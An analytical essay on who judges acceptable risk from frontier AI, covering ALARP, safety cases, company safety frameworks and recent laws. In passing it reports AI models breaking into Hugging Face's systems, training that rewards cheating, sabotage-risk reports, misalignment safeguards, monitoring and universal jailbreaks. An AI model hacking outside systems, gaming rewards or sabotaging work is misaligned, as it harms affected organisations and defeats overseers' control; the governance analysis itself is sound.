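Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a company can't satisfy the law just by staying under a fixed limit. Engineers usually say that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the owner must prove this.

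The rule matters most for risks that are neither plainly intolerable nor negligible. For example, a nuclear plant might pose a one in 100,000 yearly risk of death, which falls between the British limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million. Its operator may run it only after showing that further precautions would cost far too much for the safety they would bring.

We can write the rule as a formula. Let C be the cost of a precaution, B the money value of the harm it would prevent, and D the disproportion factor, which is greater than 1 because the law favours safety. The company must take the precaution unless

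C > D × B.

Suppose that checking users' identities costs £50,000 a year and would cut the yearly chance of a model helping someone to kill 1,000 people from four in a million to one in a million. On average, the checks would prevent 1,000 × 0.000003 = 0.003 deaths a year. If the developer values preventing a death at £2 million, B is £6,000 a year. The court in 1949 said "gross" without giving a number for D. If D is 3, the developer has to spend only up to £18,000 a year and may leave the checks out, but if D is 10, it has to spend up to £60,000 and must introduce them.

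The estimate of risk matters just as much. If the checks cut the risk ten times as much as the developer estimated, B would be £60,000 and the checks would be worth their cost even without a disproportion factor. An AI developer could easily be wrong by that much about a kind of attack that has never happened.

In a safety case written under this rule, the developer has to say which precautions it rejected and why each was too expensive. To do that, it must put a value on a life, choose D, and decide whether 1,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. It must also decide whose losses count, since identity checks cost the company money but may also take away a dissident's anonymity. Readers can then challenge these choices, whereas a developer that only has to meet a fixed limit can leave out a cheap precaution without mentioning it.

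### Who decides what is safe enough

*Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean "the system does not pose unacceptable risk". A developer that concludes its system is safe enough has made a mixed claim, because it has both estimated the risk and judged it acceptable. This is why critics of separation say that the developer's safety case can't be neutral.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that how much harm to human life is acceptable should be decided through democratic deliberation. They object to AI companies and AI safety organisations making this decision, which they say has happened because governments have not agreed on an answer for AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry.

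Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found the mathematical analysis of risk, thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends once she has put numbers on the risks. He took it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts also decide which risks people must bear. He gave an example of why numbers alone can't settle that decision. One person might lose a year to disability, or 365 people might lose a day each. The total is the same, but anyone who thinks each further day is worse for a person than the last will think it worse for one person to lose the year.

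Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI technologists have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify looser limits, especially for military AI. They also accuse these technologists of borrowing engineering terms such as "safety case" and stripping them of their meaning, so that weak assurances sound strong.

Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about authority is strong, because a company profits from releasing its model, while most of the people the model could harm have no say in the release. The complaint is less fair as a criticism of the cyber template, because Goemans and colleagues expressly decline to say how much risk is acceptable. But a developer that used the template without an outside standard would have to supply its own, which is what Khlaaf and Myers West worry about.

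Their contrast with nuclear power is also less sharp than they suggest. They cite Starr, an engineer, who recommended that a nuclear plant expose people to a yearly risk of death no higher than about one in 10,000, roughly the risk of routine living. By their account, such numbers were legitimate because elected representatives and regulators helped settle them. An AI company could likewise propose a limit without usurping anyone's authority, as long as someone else could refuse it.

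Defenders of separation can point out that a regulator or parliament could set the criterion, as Levy and Perl propose with δ, and leave the developer to argue only that its model meets it. The developer's conclusion would then be a factual claim that the risk is below the limit.

Suppose Parliament adopted the sample limit of one in ten million per year. The developer would no longer decide what probability of harm is too high. Nor would it have to weigh the benefits if Parliament had already done so. Parliament would also have partly settled which harms count, by choosing to count large numbers of deaths.

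But the developer would still have to connect the limit to its tests by saying whether a non-expert who can work like an apprentice raises the chance of a disaster above one in ten million. Goemans and colleagues think that nobody can yet reliably link test scores to numerical risks. So the developer would still rely on its own view of which scores are worrying, as it did before Parliament acted. It would also still choose the tasks, and Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks at which the model does badly.

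Parliament could go further and specify the tasks, the passing scores and the level of confidence. This would leave the developer little to judge, but it would also turn the safety case from an argument into a test that the model passes or fails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says a major benefit of safety cases is that developers can choose the methods that best suit each system. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticise the suggestion in *Safety Cases* that authorities could turn arguments into hard standards. They say safety cases come from a kind of regulation that sets goals and leaves companies free to decide how to meet them.

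A regulator could instead leave the developer free to make its own argument and then decide whether it is good enough, as British nuclear inspectors do. The safety case still wouldn't be neutral, because it would contain the developer's value judgements, but these would only be proposals for someone without a stake in the product to accept or reject. This seems to be the best version of the reply, though it requires a regulator with enough expertise to find the weak claim among dozens of sound ones.

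### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

Ryan Greenblatt worried in the Redwood Research post about what arguing for safety does to researchers. He also expects pressure on them to make the company look as good as possible, and thinks employees would be less likely to search for signs of danger. He would still allow safety cases. A company could include one in a risk report, alongside its incidents, staff interviews and a list of dangers it can't rule out, and outside reviewers could criticise it.

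In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the Nimrod fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In a 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe, which is what destroyed the aircraft.

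Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified but led its customer to think the job was complete. The ministry's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, both signed off on the work.

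This is close to what Greenblatt fears, and it happened in an industry with far more experience of safety cases than AI has. It also shows that a second and third reader may not help if they share the author's assumptions. Still, we can't tell from one disaster how often safety cases mislead people, or how many accidents they have prevented. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

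People who have written a safety case for a real AI model report some benefits. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman describes a team that had spent more than two years on safety cases, including detailed exercises for hypothetical future models. Working on current models required the team to find out exactly what security and other evidence it had, which he says changed its focus dramatically and usefully. But a team compiling Greenblatt's risk report would have to find out the same things, so Bowman's experience supports detailed work on real models more than it supports arguing for a conclusion.

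Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is criticising safety cases done badly. They call documents that just rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety", and they think much work on AI safety cases risks producing them because it starts when a model is finished. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because test aircraft did not crash. Similarly, they say, an AI developer should start its case before it trains the model. If it is worried about weapons, for example, it could alter the training so that the model learns less about them, and record the reasons. It would then keep revising the case until it withdrew the model.

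They find the same weakness in the cyber template, where the claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence of monitoring and emergency plans. They say the template should have included an argument explaining why this evidence supports the claim.

Starting the safety case early would answer part of Greenblatt's objection. A developer that discovers a danger before training can still change its plans easily, while one that discovers it a week before launch has a strong incentive to explain it away. The Nimrod example fits, since BAE Systems wrote the safety case decades after engineers had designed the aircraft. But the customer was the Ministry of Defence, and Feakins and colleagues cite the ministry with approval for considering safety over the whole life of its equipment. That approach did not protect people who were already sure the aircraft was safe.

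Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues proposed instead that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, but that decision doesn't show that a risk case would fail to correct a biased safety case.

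Building the safety case throughout development also makes assessment harder to separate from decisions, because there is no single point at which assessors hand over to managers. When engineers choose a training method because it seems safer, they are making a decision about risk, and their choice then becomes evidence in the safety case.

Long doubts that the engineers' methods carry over to advanced AI at all. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe when used as intended under specified conditions, whereas the cyber template deals with people who deliberately misuse a model in any setting they choose.

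Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is pessimistic even about safety cases that outsiders check. Under the scheme he discusses, a company that wants to deploy a model has to convince third-party auditors that it is safe, and halts development until it has addressed their concerns. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would therefore have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under great pressure to let the work continue, and companies would probably continue dangerously with the auditors' approval. He also thinks deployment is too late to stop, and compares waiting until then to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

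### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Two months before, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", in which a model is rewarded for doing well at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because unexpected complexity emerges with each new level of ability.

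Under the guidelines, developers would correct training that rewards cheating, confine models so that they can't reach outside systems, and watch them for signs of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that a live monitoring system could alert staff and automatically pause a training run before it led to harm. The article also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

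The people judging these cases would work for OpenAI. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines call for approval from senior leaders: the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. The guidelines also provide for dissent and audits. He would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers, so that the power to stop a run is not held by one level of management.

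Under this arrangement, the same three people would decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the evidence shows the risk is low enough. They know the model far better than a regulator could. But a research lead will often want the run to continue, and all three answer to a company that loses money and time when the run stops.

By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives the board a role, but "may" leaves unclear whether anyone above management has to approve a particular run.

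In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. The company's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". This suggests that the assessors will inform the people who approve a run but will not approve runs themselves.

OpenAI accepts in principle that the largest of these judgements belong to the public. It wrote in a blog post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that whether to let AI systems improve themselves must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI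 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they also thought society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to review safety cases, but it has not claimed the power to reject them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help the industry develop standards and says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

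## What company policies and laws say about reports and decisions

AI developers in Europe and the United States don't need a regulator's permission to release a model. They decide for themselves, subject to their own policies and a few recent laws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all handle both the report and the decision internally, but they divide the work differently.

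### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous AI abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented one.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the measures against each, how well those measures work, and how much risk remains.

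Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any risk that remains. The board can reverse that decision.

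OpenAI's advisory group does much of the deciding, although the formal arrangement is close to what defenders of separation want, with one set of people reporting and another deciding. OpenAI gives no figure for how small a risk must be before the safeguards have sufficiently minimised it, so the group has to judge for itself. The group also has to consider what other companies have already released. Because OpenAI asks it to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", it weighs safety against inconvenience to the company before the chief executive sees its recommendation.

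Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but reaching one only suggests that a model may have crossed the real threshold. The group then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. For the hypothetical model that succeeded in 6 of 40 trials, the group could decide either way without breaking a rule.

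The group has little protection from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and may make decisions without it. The framework also doesn't name a team that must write the two reports. The question of who would write them arose in August 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

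Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that reaches one of its risk thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, staff must show in the safety case that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, DeepMind extends this requirement to large internal deployments. The body that reviews the safety case therefore also decides how much risk is acceptable.

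### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic used to set in advance how it would respond to evaluation findings. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to apply a matching set of safeguards. Evaluators could therefore report that a model had crossed the threshold without deciding how the company should respond.

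This worked only while evaluators could tell which side of a threshold a model was on. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work.

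Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) said the new version reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, still contains thresholds, but it now lists two sets of safeguards for each one. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't commit to carrying out by itself.

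Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own commitments. One threshold concerns models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that these teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security good enough to stop very capable thieves. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

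Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective action problem, because the public faces the combined risk from every developer's models. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the company that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

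Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some outside experts criticise it. The report describes the dangers Anthropic considered, the test results and the safeguards. It also estimates the remaining risk and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make the "ultimate determination" about deployment and development plans.

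Anthropic puts the finding and the decision in one document, and the same two approvers sign off on both. But it keeps the factual information and the risk analysis under separate headings, so readers who think Anthropic exaggerates the benefits of its models can still use the test results.

The timing of Risk Reports is more of a problem, because Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but if it starts using a model internally between two reports, it may explain that decision in the next one. Deciding first and explaining later resembles the nitrite case, in which the FDA was considering action before its scientists had evaluated the critical data, though Anthropic must at least say whether its earlier decision still looks reasonable.

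### Whether findings should bind the company

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite. He argued that some of the old requirements had distorted safety work. He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

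The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late because the testers were improving their methods, and Anthropic had to list this as a failure to follow the policy. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It also concluded that an early threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help, would have triggered safeguards that such models did not need.

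But Anthropic corrected those requirements in 2024 and kept the link between findings and safeguards. The examples support replacing bad rules more than they support giving findings no fixed consequence.

Karnofsky's side has a better argument from incentives. If finding that a model is over the threshold would delay its launch by six months, everyone at the company has a reason to read unclear evidence as showing that it is under. If an evaluator's finding triggers nothing, she can write that a model is dangerous, and her colleagues have less reason to pressure her. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given rivals' models. A company would find this hard to admit if doing so stopped the launch.

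The objection is that a finding has less effect on decisions if it binds nobody. A manager who reads that a model poses significant risk now only has to explain why the benefits are greater, and a company that wants to sell a model can always find benefits to cite. Karnofsky can reply that the old commitments were weaker than they looked, since Anthropic could rewrite them and eventually did. But a rewrite needs the board's approval and leaves two versions for outsiders to compare, while an executive who decides that the benefits outweigh the risks leaves much less evidence of having lowered the standard.

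In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, cautiously side with Karnofsky. They welcome the Risk Reports for their transparency but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it wouldn't follow. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

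### When rivals' risks help to justify a decision

Anthropic follows a stricter procedure if it thinks AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world but proceeds on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. In its Risk Report, it must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe the benefits of continuing. It must also state what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

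If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve it. Normally, both receive the report only after its approval.

The rule makes sense because any company with a competitor can make the marginal risk argument, and the argument becomes stronger as the industry becomes more dangerous. The trustees are also further from the company's commercial interests than its executives are. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major or minor role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy's terms, so he could end up deciding whether his own approval is enough.

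The Trust has gained other powers since February. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its consent to the choice of reviewer. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that a reader would need. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the company has decided.

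| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | Staff compile the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Staff write a safety case |
| Who reviews it | Colleagues, usually some outside experts, and sometimes a formal outside reviewer | The Safety Advisory Group, which may consult outside experts | A governance body inside the company |
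| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or someone he designates; the board can reverse the decision | The same governance body |
| Where acceptable risk is set | In each Risk Report, by comparing risks with benefits | Case by case, when the group and then the chief executive judge whether safeguards are sufficient | Case by case, when the body judges whether the safety case is adequate |

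### Do thresholds fixed in advance keep evaluators neutral?

Defenders of separation can accept that someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and propose that the company do so before testing the model. For example, management might set a threshold of 20 per cent, and the evaluators would later report whether the model reached it without having to judge whether the threshold was right.

Setting the threshold in advance has advantages, for the same reason that the Red Book's defaults did. Someone still makes a value judgement, but they make it earlier and put it where others can read it. The evaluators can stay neutral afterwards only if the threshold is clear and the company doesn't change it.

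OpenAI's threshold for cyber risk was not clear enough to prevent a dispute over which safeguards it required. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to reach High in that category. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts then accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards its framework required against misalignment (the model pursuing aims of its own). OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work for long periods without human direction, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

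Both readings have some basis in the framework. The list of safeguards for a model at High includes protection against misalignment whenever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, with no other condition. The words "in conjunction with" come from the neighbouring description of the risk. OpenAI could argue that a safeguard is pointless when the risk it addresses is absent, while its critics could argue that the requirement was plain and the company found an exception when it needed one. The evaluators could not settle the disagreement by testing the model's cyber skills more carefully.

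OpenAI was even less specific about its Critical threshold. It wrote in 2025 that if a model reached Critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet defined.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level of cyber ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI let work on Astra continue where it met strict new security requirements, and kept many other tasks paused until they met the requirements.

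According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on 1 September that the model had reached Critical. Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on whether the new requirements count as the standard it had left unspecified. The requirements may well be good, but OpenAI made the most important judgement when it already had the model, which is what a threshold fixed in advance is supposed to prevent.

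Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. By late November OpenAI had introduced its new safety reviews but appears not to have published a new version of the framework.

Anthropic has revised its thresholds more openly and logs every change. Its threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to define. One way for a model to cross it is to help double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

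In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies when progress would have slowed without AI's help. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 to 3 without AI, but stays at 9 with it. AI has more than doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and progress is no faster than before. That is a sensible reason, but someone who thinks the present pace is already too fast would have drawn the line elsewhere. An evaluator can apply Anthropic's threshold without agreeing with it, though she needs to state which version she used.

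### Clauses about competitors

A company can also keep its threshold but change what it must do when a model crosses it. OpenAI may loosen the safeguards its framework requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening its own safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

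These conditions are better than nothing, but they still let safeguards weaken gradually. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model creates a yearly chance of catastrophe of 10 in a million, and OpenAI would add 0.5 in a million by loosening its own safeguards. OpenAI could fairly say that this increase isn't meaningful. But if ten companies reasoned the same way, together they would add 5 in a million and raise the total risk by half, even though each would still be more careful than the original rival.

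Under its policy, Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with models at that level can make strong arguments that their own risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary.

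That leaves out the case in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely case given how fiercely the companies compete. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its clauses don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A report on its own model can't supply that information, because the missing facts concern other companies' secrets.

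Google DeepMind reserved a similar freedom in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Thresholds shared by all companies would remove much of the reason for these clauses. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want such thresholds. InfoCom reports that they would base them on other evaluations and on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models do.

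Perplexity involves no list of harms, which makes it look neutral, but somebody still has to decide which value is dangerous. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published values with internal software, so outsiders can't check them. Altman and Brockman would let the thresholds change as trust in safety techniques grows, so people would have to decide again each time.

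### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. A company that signs the safety part of the code must set criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether its model meets them, and proceed only if it does. It must then send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that includes its reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

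The code is therefore designed to link test findings to the deployment decision. A report that contained only test results would not comply. The company chooses its own criteria but must disclose its value judgement to a public authority.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties under European and Californian law. The company promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It also promises to document why it considers a risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail. The framework sorts models into tiers by ability but sets no limit on the probability of harm. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for EU purposes.

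The law changed which harms OpenAI considers. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The EU code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, so OpenAI's newer document includes it. But OpenAI still decided how much to measure. It has defined no tiers for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with it than testing beforehand.

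The two documents also have different thresholds for severity. The document for regulators covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's evaluators could therefore use the same facts to describe a danger as severe in one document and below the threshold in the other.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly regulates what companies publish. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a transparency report with each new advanced model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The framework must explain how the company reviews these assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law therefore requires companies to connect their assessments to their deployment decisions, but it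 does not set an acceptable level of risk. Unlike the EU code, it also does not require a company to justify accepting a particular risk.

A company can comply by reporting accurately on a model it should never have released. It also has an incentive to keep its framework vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate. But a false statement about catastrophic risk can now lead to a fine, which gives evaluators some protection against managers who want the findings to look better than they are.

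California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown more interest in companies' decisions than in their reports. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes him as calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It also quotes him as blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, a complaint that more accurate test reports would not answer.

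The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have disagreed with a company about whether a risk was acceptable. Before the governor signed the act in December, she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and seem to have removed the ban. The final act, like SB 53, mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and leaves deployment decisions to them.

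Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, in which somebody outside the company checks its work. This separates people more than it separates facts from values. How much it helps depends on what the auditor has to judge. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review expressly excludes the results of those procedures. An auditor with the same task could find that a company had followed every step, even if it had accepted a risk that most people would reject. An auditor who had to judge the risk itself would need a standard for what risk is acceptable, and would face the same difficulty as the company.

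A safety framework's legal form does not guarantee that it reduces risks enough. METR (2025) wrote a template framework for developers, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### How clearly companies state the risk they accept

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the twelve published policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries where accidents can kill many people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process.

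Several criteria concerned risk tolerance, the study's term for acceptable risk. A company got some credit for describing its tolerance in words and more for attaching probabilities to it. For example, "We will prevent catastrophic cyberattacks" would get little credit, while a commitment to accept at most a one in a million chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people would get more. OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths gives the severity of the harm but no probability.

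The graders also checked whether the company had used public consultation or guidance from regulators to set its risk tolerance, and whether it had given a justification if it accepted more risk than other industries do.

The twelve policies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored only 52 per cent, so a few careless firms do not fully explain the low scores. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical risk tolerance or said what level of model ability would make them pause development.

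The study graded documents, so a company may behave more or less carefully than its grade suggests. The criteria also reward precision that may not be possible yet. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit in their cyber template because current tests could not justify one, and they would have lost marks for that here. The graders would presumably reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the number down.

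The consultation criteria matter because a developer could state a clear risk tolerance that is still reckless. For example, it could announce that it accepts a one in a hundred chance of disaster each year and earn credit for clarity. That figure would be harder to defend to the people who would bear the risk, but the EU code and the three state laws still allow a company to choose its tolerance without asking them.

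## Outside evaluators that publish findings without deciding

A company can choose its own tolerance for risk and still let someone else do the testing. Several organisations test AI models, or review companies' own tests, but have no power over what a company releases. Britain's AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has the largest testing team of any government body.

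The AI Safety Institute decided early on not to give verdicts. It wrote in its statement of approach that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe" (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It offered developers feedback but did not vouch for the feedback's accuracy or take responsibility for their release decisions. The institute had tested 16 models by the time its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote *Our First Year*. They said that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed the safety of a model.

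Part of the reason was scientific. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the science as too young for anyone to give confident assurances that a system is safe.

In December 2025 the institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of tests. According to the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report is not meant to recommend policies or assess AI's real-world risks. The press release nevertheless praises "huge strides" in safeguards because the institute's testers took several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general way round a model's safety rules), compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. It also says that every system they tested remains vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A minister who wants to reassure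 people and a critic can therefore each emphasise a different finding.

### Other bodies, and how close they come to a verdict

The International AI Safety Report involves no testing of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the team that drafts it, and experts from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union contribute. Like the climate panel, it makes no policy recommendations, but it still affects what governments do. For example, the AI Safety Institute used the interim edition to help decide which risks were critical enough to test for.

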